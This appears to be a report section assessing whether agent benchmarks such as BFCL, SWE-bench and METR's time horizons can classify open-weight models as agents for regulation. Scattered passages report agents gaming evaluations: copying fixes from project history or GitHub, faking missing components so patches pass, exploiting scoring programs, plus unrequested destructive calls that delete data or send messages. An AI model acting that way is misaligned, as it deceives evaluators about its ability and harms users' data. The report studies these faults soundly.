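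The experiment shows that a score of zero can be an artefact, but it did not find a strong agent that BFCL missed. With the right adapter, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still solved only 19% of the base multi-turn conversations. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks, its executed calls rose from 0 to 636, but it solved only 10 tasks instead of 7, a difference that chance could explain. Phi-4-mini similarly scored 0% in all four categories in Kovalenko and Redchych's study because its registered handler never decoded a call, so that result doesn't show what the model could do with another decoder. Oh and colleagues addressed the same problem with a lenient parser, which helped base models on the same leaderboard.

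A regulator could require a working handler before accepting a score. It would have to write or check the handler itself, since a developer that wanted its model classed as a tool would have no reason to fix a broken one.

Models can also score low because they ask questions. Liu and Han examined why GPT-5.4, a strong closed model, scored 34.0% on the multi-turn tasks, below open models with 27 and 9 billion parameters. Half the conversations include a turn where something the model needs is missing. Under BFCL's own definition of the task, the model should ask for it, but the grader skips that turn, so asking adds nothing to the score. If the model asks again later, the scripted user cannot reply, the turn ends without a function call, and the conversation is marked as failed.

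To test whether models act only when they should, Liu and Han matched 223 of these turns with the same turn in the base variant, where nothing is missing. The right choice is to act on the complete turn and hold back on the incomplete one. GPT-5.4 did this 80.7% of the time, the best of seven models, but it ranked sixth by BFCL's official score on the same conversations. When Liu and Han added a short instruction to act directly and not ask questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the choice did not detectably change, but its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. In the category with missing details, it rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, enough to cross a 40% cutoff.

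GPT-5.4 is not open-weight, but anyone running an open-weight model can add the same sentence. Testers who want to know what a model can easily be made to do should try such prompts before recording a low score. Liu and Han also found 31 faulty answer keys, and they cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL V4, that found 18.5% disagreement between the automatic graders and human reviewers.

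### Actions that nobody asked for

Kovalenko and Redchych built their benchmark, CAREFUL-Bench, because BFCL's multi-turn grader doesn't check how a model reaches the final state. A model that deletes a file and then recreates it scores the same as one that never touched it. They executed each of the 128 functions in BFCL's simulated services, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 changed it. Two people and two language models then judged which of the 49 are destructive, meaning they delete data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. The researchers counted a function as destructive if any of the four judged it so, which gave 24 destructive functions.

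CAREFUL-Bench replays recorded BFCL runs call by call. A conversation passes only if it passes BFCL's own check, contains no destructive call beyond those in the reference, and does not repeat a change, such as by posting the same message twice. Grading uses no language model. The researchers applied the benchmark to 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, xLAM, Falcon, Granite, Hammer and Phi families.

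The stricter score ranked the 11 models almost exactly as BFCL did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on the base conversations, where 1 would mean an identical order. The gaps between the models changed more. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the leader, made 48 unrequested destructive calls in 200 conversations, which lowered its score from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 17 and fell from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it ahead of Llama-xLAM-2-8B.

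A cutoff depends on the scores themselves, so the high correlation is less reassuring than it seems. xLAM-2-3B's average over all four categories dropped from 58.1% to 48.4%, which would put it below a 50% cutoff even though its rank stayed the same. Five of the 11 models also averaged under 7% on BFCL's own score, and no plausible adjustment would move those far.

Using the stricter score to decide who bears agent duties has a further problem. CAREFUL-Bench lowers the score of a model that deletes files or sends messages without being told to, yet xLAM-2-3B, which falls below the cutoff, is if anything riskier to run as an agent than its official score implies. CAREFUL-Bench is a good measure for choosing a model to deploy. BFCL's more forgiving score is better suited to sorting models into tools and agents, and a record of destructive calls could go alongside it as a separate finding.

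To test what happens when the user can answer, the researchers also replaced BFCL's silent script with one that replies to questions and approves or refuses proposed actions. Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average, while the two xLAM models, which hardly ever ask, did not measurably change. Requests for permission remained rare. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than six with approval for every such call.

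### Training on the public tasks

BFCL's tasks and answer keys are public, and researchers have begun to use them as practice material. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) uses a curated subset of V4's multi-turn tasks to develop reusable skills that are added to an agent's prompt. This is a legitimate way to improve tool use, but if an agent with these skills is tested on the same leaderboard, contamination can raise its score.

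Training on the public test conversations can have a large effect on a cutoff. If a developer trains a model on 80% of the conversations, and the model then solves 90% of those and 30% of the rest, its public score would be 78%, while its score on unfamiliar conversations would be 30%.

Holding back some of the tasks does not fully solve this, because BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks are only 200 conversations in four variants. If a researcher trains on a random 80% of the tasks and tests on the rest, more than 99% of the test tasks will have at least one other variant of the same conversation in the training set, with nearly the same dialogue and largely the same answer. A valid split has to keep all four variants of a conversation together.

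Training on other data can also raise some scores while lowering others. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model further on tool use. One version gained 9.5 points on the base multi-turn conversations but lost 57 points on non-live single calls, so whether it passed a cutoff could depend on which category the cutoff used. After they cleaned the training data, the model recovered most of its accuracy on single calls and kept its multi-turn gain, but it became worse at recognising when to make no call.

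A regulator could stop models from benefiting from memorised answers by writing new conversations and keeping them private. But if those conversations used the same simulated services, a model that had practised with the 128 functions would still have an advantage, so the services would have to be new too.

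## Software-engineering agent scores, contamination and faulty tasks

The specialist function-calling models did best when a scripted user gave them every value a call needed. Software-engineering benchmarks have no such script, so the agent has to work out which files to read, what to change and when to stop. A high score on one should therefore be better evidence of agent capability than a high BFCL score, as long as it doesn't come from contamination or faulty tasks.

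### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source projects on GitHub. Each task begins with an *issue*, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project later resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses one from the web framework Django, whose login code queried the database even when the user gave no username. The maintainers fixed this with two lines that make the code return early.

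The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It can search the files, run programs and edit the code, and its changes form a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before and must still pass, to check that the patch broke nothing else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, but its patch need not resemble the maintainers' fix.

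The benchmark now has several versions:

| Version | Year | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | Issues from 12 Python projects |
| Verified | 2024 | 500 | Engineers removed unclear or unfairly tested tasks |
| Pro (public part) | 2025 | 731 | Larger changes, more languages, added written requirements |
| Pro V2 | 2026 | 642 | Engineers repaired or discarded faulty Pro tasks |

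OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 original tasks, of which 500 remained. Vals AI, a company that tests models, classes 455 of these as taking an hour or less and three as taking more than four hours. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 that require changing only one or two lines. Pro's own tasks each require at least ten changed lines, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. Deng, Da and colleagues also kept 858 further tasks private and bought another 276 from the code of start-up companies.

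### Open-weight scores from 2024 to 2026

Scores on Verified cover the longest period. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran seven early models five times each with one simple scaffold in *SWE-rebench*. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team tested the current models itself. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because developers usually report their own results. The team's figures below come from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a blog post narrated by a language model, so they are less certain than the rest. The developers' figures for 2026 come from Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores and does not always make clear who ran the test.

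| Model | Year | Independent score | Developer's score | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2024 | 4.9% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 11.3% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 18.1% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December) | 2024 | 35.2% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 8.8% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
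| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 16.0% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March) | 2025 | 39.7% | | Badertdinov and colleagues |
| SWE-Reasoner 32B | 2025 | | 46% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 23.9% | | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| DeepSWE-preview | 2025 | 31.4% | | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 70.8% | | SWE-bench team, per gu-log |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 72.8% | | SWE-bench team, per gu-log |
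| MiniMax M2.5 | 2026 | 75.8% | 80.2% | SWE-bench team, per gu-log |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 72.8% | 79.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | | 80.2% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 2026 | about 96% | | Vals AI |

The last figure is a weighted average of Vals AI's scores for each length of task. The testers used different scaffolds and settings, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. Where a model has both kinds of score, the developer's is 4 to 6 points higher, so MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash would each be above a 78% cutoff on the developer's score and below it on the other. The gap doesn't imply dishonesty, since DeepSeek's figure is for a setting called Max and developers generally tune the set-up to their own model.

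No score cutoff separates the models in the table that were trained as agents from the ordinary chat models. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained on software-engineering tasks, scored 31.4%. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general chat model, scored 35.2% and 39.7%. SWE-Reasoner, which *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes as a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored higher than all of these. A cutoff low enough to include DeepSWE-preview would also include both versions of DeepSeek-V3.

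Deng and colleagues compared models under one scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. With a cost limit of two dollars per task, SWE-smith-32B, which was trained on records of agents repairing code, solved 6.8%. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, solved 3.4%, and OpenAI's closed chat model GPT-4o solved 4.9%. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, solved 27.7% with a looser cost limit. Agent training may have doubled the small model's score, but it mattered less than the difference in size.

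The table has no independent scores between 40% and 70%. Every model below this gap dates from 2024 or 2025, and every model above it from 2026. A 50% cutoff would therefore sort these models the same way as their release year, which can be checked without running a test. Part of the gap probably exists because the table lacks large models from the second half of 2025. A test would add the most information for small models published in 2026, which rarely appear on leaderboards.

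The 2026 rows also include no model known to lack agent training, so they do not indicate how a modern chat-only model would score. The early results do indicate why some chat models fail. Badertdinov and colleagues expected more from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which writes code well, but found in its records that it often invented the computer's replies or repeated the same formatting error until the run ended. Its 4.9% score reflects trouble working in a loop, which a cutoff for agents should detect, though the format the scaffold required may have caused some of the trouble.

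### Saturation and the Hard split

In September 2025, the best system Deng and colleagues tested solved 43.6% of Pro's public tasks. A year later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on the repaired version, with 50 minutes for each task. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, solved 99.4%, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. The three open-weight models scored as follows, with 95% ranges in brackets. The ranges for the Hard tasks are calculated here from the number solved.

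| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (96.0–98.5) | 88.2% (77–94) |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (93.8–97.0) | 84.3% (72–92) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (87.3–92.0) | 56.9% (43–69) |

The repairs account for some of the rise since 2025. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 were solved by no system on the old version, and 15 are now solved by all the frontier systems. Scores on Pro and V2 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

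V2 is close to *saturation*, meaning that most strong models score near the maximum. If a regulator set a cutoff at 95%, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would be above it and Inkling below. GLM-5.3 solved 614 tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, would miss the cutoff with 609. Both models' ranges include 95%, so another run could reverse the result. When scores are near the maximum, a few flaky tests or unlucky runs can decide how a model is classified.

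A low cutoff avoids that trouble. At 50%, all eleven systems would count as agent-capable, which is very likely correct, since each completes most of a large set of multi-file programming tasks. If the same cutoff flagged more open-weight models every year, that would not be a fault, because more of them can do the work. But V2's results don't show whether 50% is a better cutoff than 20% or 80%. No system in the study scored near those values, and no one tested the models that a regulator would find hard to classify.

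Dan and colleagues made the Hard split to separate systems that the full set cannot distinguish. They found 54 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and removed three after expert review, leaving 51. The split separates models most clearly when their overall scores hide a weakness. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solves 30. A cutoff of 70% on the Hard split would put Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 above the line and Inkling below it, and none of their ranges includes 70%.

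Inkling solves nine in ten of all V2 tasks, so it is agent-capable by any ordinary standard. The Hard split distinguishes good coding agents from better ones, so a cutoff based on it would suit a rule with several tiers of duties but not one that separates agents from tools. The scores also depend on which models were used to select the tasks. If a task was included partly because two models failed it by chance, those models will probably do better on it next time, and a new model will look strong on it from the start. The split has 51 tasks, so each is worth about two points, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of them depending on the scaffold.

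Another option is to keep writing harder tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents use an average of 27 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Frontier agents solve fewer than 30% of the tasks. A 50% cutoff would therefore class every model as a tool, including those that solve almost all of V2. Twenty tasks are also too few for a precise score.

Some tests still separate open-weight models without such extremes. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind the web framework of that name, ran 12 models 63 times each on its own coding tasks. Kimi K3 passed 90% of its runs, GLM 5.3 79%, GLM 5.2 67% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 65%. However, the tasks all concern one framework, and a 70% cutoff would separate two successive GLM models that differ by about eight passed runs.

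### Memorised fixes

The issues in SWE-bench and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so contamination is hard to avoid. For this concern, Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, *The SWE-bench illusion: When state-of-the-art LLMs remember instead of reason*.

In early 2026, OpenAI looked for direct evidence of contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the Verified tasks over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the description, fix and tests for each task. All three models could supply some fixes or task details from memory. GPT-5.2 produced the right file, function and added condition from a short hint about the Django login issue. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change for another Django task from the task's number alone.

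All three models are closed, so this doesn't establish how much open-weight models remember. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) included an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the Verified tasks without changing what the code does. Their software renamed files, functions and variables consistently throughout each project, reordered definitions, rewrote the code around the bug and reworded the issue. It then translated the agent's edits back into the original names so the usual tests could grade them.

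Disguising the code lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 72.8% to 66.8%, and three closed models lost between 8 and 14 points. Under a 70% cutoff, that drop would move DeepSeek V4 Flash from agent to tool. The model also needed about twice as many actions per task. Nearly all the drop came from renaming, which suggests that agents were using familiar names to find the right place in the code quickly.

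A disguise might simply make the tasks harder. Chen and colleagues checked this by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 17.3% both with and without the disguise. That supports the memory explanation, but the test covered one closed model that solved only 19 tasks, so its score had little room to fall. Familiarity with Django is also useful in an agent that will work on Django, but it makes the score a misleading guide to what the model could do with code it has never seen.

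Disguising a project also doesn't erase the memory of a fix, so the 6-point loss is probably a low estimate of what memory contributes. A review of Verified tasks is another sign that it contributes more. Engineers examined 138 tasks for OpenAI that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found that at least 59.4%, or 82 tasks, had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. A model with no memory of the fixes should struggle to get much above 84% on the benchmark. To average about 96%, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, a model would have to pass at least 60 of the 82. DeepSeek V4 Pro may have guessed some details from each project's conventions, but recall is the simpler explanation for passing so many.

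### Faulty tasks

OpenAI's engineers found two main flaws in those 82 tasks. In 49, the tests pass only if the solution is written in a particular way. One requires a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. In one of these, the issue describes only one of the three bugs that the original fix dealt with, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch runs only the 484 tasks that work on its own systems.

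SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, used an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code, supervised by researchers, then judged 200 of these tasks broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by a single author, reports a separate audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

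Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so they changed or removed 480 (66%). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 30%, because the two figures measure different things. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran an entire project's tests and sometimes ran out of memory.

Their procedure is a reasonable model for anyone who maintains a test with legal consequences. AI agents flagged possible defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every flag. When a test required something missing from the instructions, the engineers added it to the instructions and did not change the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. The 404 hours are about ten weeks of full-time work for one person, which a regulator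 could manage.

### Answers within the agent's reach

OpenAI reported that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a score of 80.3% is suspiciously high. Some broken tasks are too easy, which explains part of the high score, but agents could also find answers during the test.

Early versions of Pro's test environment contained the project's later history, including the fix itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from that history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that the model's developers altered the environment before running Pro to keep their agent from reading the answers in the project's logs. Pro scores from different developers may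 therefore come from different versions of the test.

An agent with internet access can also look up a project's published fix. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model solved 351 tasks by reproducing published fixes, but solved only 237 of them once they blocked access to GitHub. The model could evidently have solved about two-thirds of the tasks without copying. The other 114 could raise a score on a 731-task benchmark by up to 15.6 percentage points.

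Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which blocked the known leaks and refined 102 tasks. After these changes, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed. Assuming it attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 points, even though the refinements should have made some tasks easier to pass.

Cheating of this kind is hard for a regulator to interpret. The copied solutions are little evidence of whether the model can repair code, but a model that finds the answer on its own has carried out several steps towards a goal. If the cutoff is meant to detect agents, a pass obtained this way is partly valid, though it can't be compared with a pass by a model that had no internet access.

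### Which way each error moves a model

Memorised fixes, answers the agent can access, instructions that give away the solution and tests that check too little all raise scores and produce false positives. Overly strict tests, missing or contradictory instructions and broken grading software lower scores and produce false negatives.

Most of the defects in Pro's tasks lowered scores. Dan and colleagues classified the 480 tasks and found that 403 had a type of defect that makes correct solutions fail, 56 had one that makes the task too easy, and 21 fit neither group. Similarly, OpenAI's audit found that tests that check too little were the main fault in only 4% to 9% of the benchmark.

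Together, the two kinds of faulty task can narrow the gap between models' scores. Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's tasks reject every solution, 10% accept any solution, and the other 70% are sound. A model that solves a share *s* of the sound tasks will score 0.7*s* + 0.1. One that solves 90% of them scores 73%, and one that solves 10% scores 17%, so a real difference of 80 points shrinks to 56. A 50% cutoff then identifies only models that solve more than about 57% of the sound tasks. A model that solves 55% of them scores 48.5% and is classed as a tool.

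Suppose a second model has the same skill but has memorised the fixes for half of the tasks whose tests reject any other fix. It scores 58.5%. The two models would behave alike on a new project, but the cutoff puts them in different classes. Faulty tests lower every model's score, while memorisation restores some points only to models that have seen the answers, so the two effects do not cancel out across a group of models. Correcting the faulty tasks also reduces the effect of memorisation, because a model can solve a fair task without having seen the answer.

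A regulator cannot correct for these errors by moving the cutoff, because they vary from model to model. In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 6 points, while the closed models lost up to 14.

### Fresh tasks and sealed tests

One remedy for contamination is to test a model on issues filed after it was trained. SWE-rebench, by Badertdinov and colleagues, collects such tasks automatically. Its software finds resolved issues, and a language model writes instructions for installing each project. The software then runs the project's tests before and after the real fix, and keeps the task only if some tests fail before the fix and all of those pass after it. Because every issue has a date, the team can flag results from models newer than the tasks. SWE-bench-Live, which Chen and colleagues describe as a continuously updated benchmark, follows the same principle.

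Badertdinov and colleagues compared seven open-weight models on Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, Llama 3.3 from 18.1% to 11.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 16.0% to 12.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, but a 15% cutoff would flag four of them on Verified and only the two DeepSeek models on the newer tasks. Contamination could explain the drops, but so could faulty tasks. The researchers acknowledge that automatic collection lets through some tasks that no one could solve from the description, which lowers every model's score.

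Fresh tasks also make scores unstable. AI-Radar reported that GLM-5 solved 42.1% of 48 new SWE-rebench tasks in January 2026, and its *SWE-rebench* update put the February result at 62.8% of 57 tasks. MiniMax M2.5 went from 39.6% to 54.6%. Neither model had improved, but the tasks were different, and AI Productivity notes that the February round also dropped an 80-step limit and removed worked examples from the prompt. Both models would have failed a 50% cutoff in January and passed it in February.

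A regulator could make the cutoff more comparable between batches of tasks by running a few reference models on each new batch and setting the cutoff relative to their scores. This would help only partly, because the gaps between models also change. GLM-5 was 9.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in January and 2.5 points behind in February. Larger batches would help more, and they are easier to assemble for open-weight models. Published weights do not change, so issues filed after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, and a tester can pool a year's worth. This does not work for copies that someone has since trained further.

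The other remedy is to isolate the test environment. In Dan and colleagues' protocol, the agent can connect only to the server that runs the model, and the environment contains no later project history. The grader then applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project. This matters because some agents that could not download a missing component made a fake one outside their patch. Patches that relied on these fakes passed in the agents' own environments but failed in the clean copy. A fake inside the patch can still get through, so the team also inspects the patches.

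Sealing the test cannot remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues list this as a limitation of V2, because its projects and their fixes were public before developers trained the models. Pro's designers hoped to avoid the problem by choosing projects with *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. They expected developers to leave such code out of their training data. OpenAI found some memorisation on Pro, though less than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

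Private tasks would be a better test, and they are easier to keep secret with open-weight models, which testers can run on a machine with no outside connection. Testing a closed model means sending the tasks to the developer's servers. SWE-Bench Pro's 858 private tasks and its tasks from start-ups were an attempt at such a test. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of the start-up tasks and 22.7% of the public ones, though the start-ups' code may simply be harder. Deng and colleagues listed no open-weight model in the start-up results.

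A regulator that wants to classify a model before release also needs private tasks, which already exist and which no developer has seen. Issues newer than a model accumulate only after its training ends, so the weights may be public before there are enough issues to test it on. The regulator would have to commission the private tasks, check them as carefully as Dan and colleagues checked theirs, and replace them whenever they leak.

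## Task horizons measured in human working time

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so GLM-5's result could change sharply from one month's repair tasks to the next. A task horizon corrects for difficulty by measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled human. A regulator could then set the cutoff at a length of work, such as one hour, and explain it to someone who has never heard of the benchmark.

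### How METR calculates a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and describes the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that takes one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as a one-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

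METR then connects the model to a scaffold and adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks. On the main set, the model gets six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and text. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program and correct their scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, so a regulator could run it on a few dozen prominent models, but not on every model on a download site.

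Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

`P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the length at which the curve passes 80%.

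A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR (2026) tried to correct the misreading that the agent can work alone for that long. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

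In January 2026 METR released a new version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people have timed only five of the 31. The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but it still runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. The revision also changed the estimates, mainly because of the new tasks and chance. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, so it falls below a three-hour cutoff on the old version and above it on the new one.

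### Success at 50% or at 80%

Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes in METR's published results. These two points determine the whole curve. At the 80% horizon, (12/58)^*b* must equal one quarter, so *b* is about 0.88. A four-hour task is 4.14 times as long as the 50% horizon, and 4.14 to the power 0.88 is about 3.5. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1/4.5, or about 22%, on a four-hour task and about 13% on an eight-hour task.

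The real rate on long tasks is probably lower. In an informal plot of METR's results by task, posted in *louismegatron's shortform*, the forum user louismegatron found that beyond a certain length Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed, while the best closed models sometimes succeeded. Repeated attempts would help little on such tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study, also supports a lower rate. It drops METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily outside that range. Kimi's 80% point lies within that range, so a single smooth curve is likely to understate how quickly its success falls on longer tasks.

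Fithian's result also affects where a cutoff could go. If a 3-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as a 30-minute one, a small gain in ability can raise the model's horizon most of the way from 3 minutes to 30. A ten-minute cutoff would then separate models that hardly differ in ability. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain, so a cutoff of an hour or more should reflect a larger difference.

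The required success rate, 50% or 80%, is also a cutoff. On the older 170-task version, three open-weight models would count as agent-capable with a 30-minute cutoff at 50%: Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. With the same 30-minute cutoff at 80%, no open-weight model would qualify, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be the only closed model that did.

A regulator could compensate by setting a shorter cutoff for the 80% horizon, but no conversion between the two horizons works for every model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had 80% horizons of 27 minutes on the older version, but their 50% horizons were 138 and 289 minutes. DeepSeek-V3 and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 both had 80% horizons of 4 minutes, but their 50% horizons were 18 and 32 minutes.

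A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued that users need more reliability when success is hard to verify or failure is costly. By that reasoning, a time horizon measured at 80% success suits a buyer who will leave an agent unsupervised. A regulator worried about misuse should prefer one measured at 50% or less, because someone attempting a break-in can often tell whether it worked and try again.

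### Open-weight models on METR's scale

METR has published horizons for six open-weight models on the older Time Horizon 1.0, not counting the obsolete GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. The last two columns compare each model with a closed model that has a similar 50% horizon, using METR's values and the models' release dates.

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Similar closed model | Months behind |
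|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 min | 25 s | below GPT-4 (5 min) | over 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | 56 s | GPT-4 (5 min) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version (19 min) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 32 min | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version (30 min) | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | 7 min | o1 (41 min) | 8 |
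| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 12 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 min) | 9 |

The estimates are imprecise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon has an interval of 28 to 94 minutes, and a model with a similar horizon on the same tasks should have one about as wide. Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b could therefore fall on either side of a one-hour cutoff, and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 probably could too. The other three can be placed below it with some confidence.

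None of the six has a result on Time Horizon 1.1. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because models far from the frontier at release would hardly affect the trend it was tracking. The tracker's update log, which ends in May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. The leading open-weight models have changed since then. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.2, none of which the log lists.

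METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the original DeepSeek-R1 had a 50% horizon of 35 minutes on an earlier suite of 76 tasks, slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did not natively support function calling at the time, so a feature test for tool calls would have classed it as a tool rather than an agent. METR told it to write commands in marked blocks of text, which the scaffold ran. The model sometimes invented the results of commands that had not run, but it could still do many tasks that required planning, running commands and reacting to the results. METR suspected that basic training for agentic work could raise its performance significantly.

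The measure therefore detected an ability that documentation would not have revealed. The two methods agree more closely for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the model as designed for agentic workflows, and the model's horizon is one of the longest in the table.

The DeepSeek report also shows that a model's horizon can change with the test. DeepSeek-V3 had a horizon of almost 33 minutes on the earlier suite but 18 on Time Horizon 1.0, so a 30-minute cutoff would class the same weights as an agent on the first and a tool on the second. DeepSeek-R1's horizon was only about two minutes longer than V3's on the earlier suite, so it might have dropped below 30 minutes too.

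Other measurements of open-weight models don't provide time horizons. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that reports the share of tasks solved on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified and two cybersecurity benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. The seven models it compared scored between 25.4% and 66.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The models can be ranked by these scores, but converting the scores to hours would require timing people on the same tasks and fitting a curve.

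### What an hour means

One advantage of using a time horizon as a classifier is that its unit, human working time, has a meaning outside the benchmark. Lawmakers can discuss whether a system that completes an hour of skilled work should carry agent duties, whereas few could say what 40% on BFCL implies. The tasks also resemble what Aguirre's definition describes, since each requires the model to choose a series of actions. METR keeps most of the tasks private, which limits contamination, but to test an open-weight model it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and retains no data.

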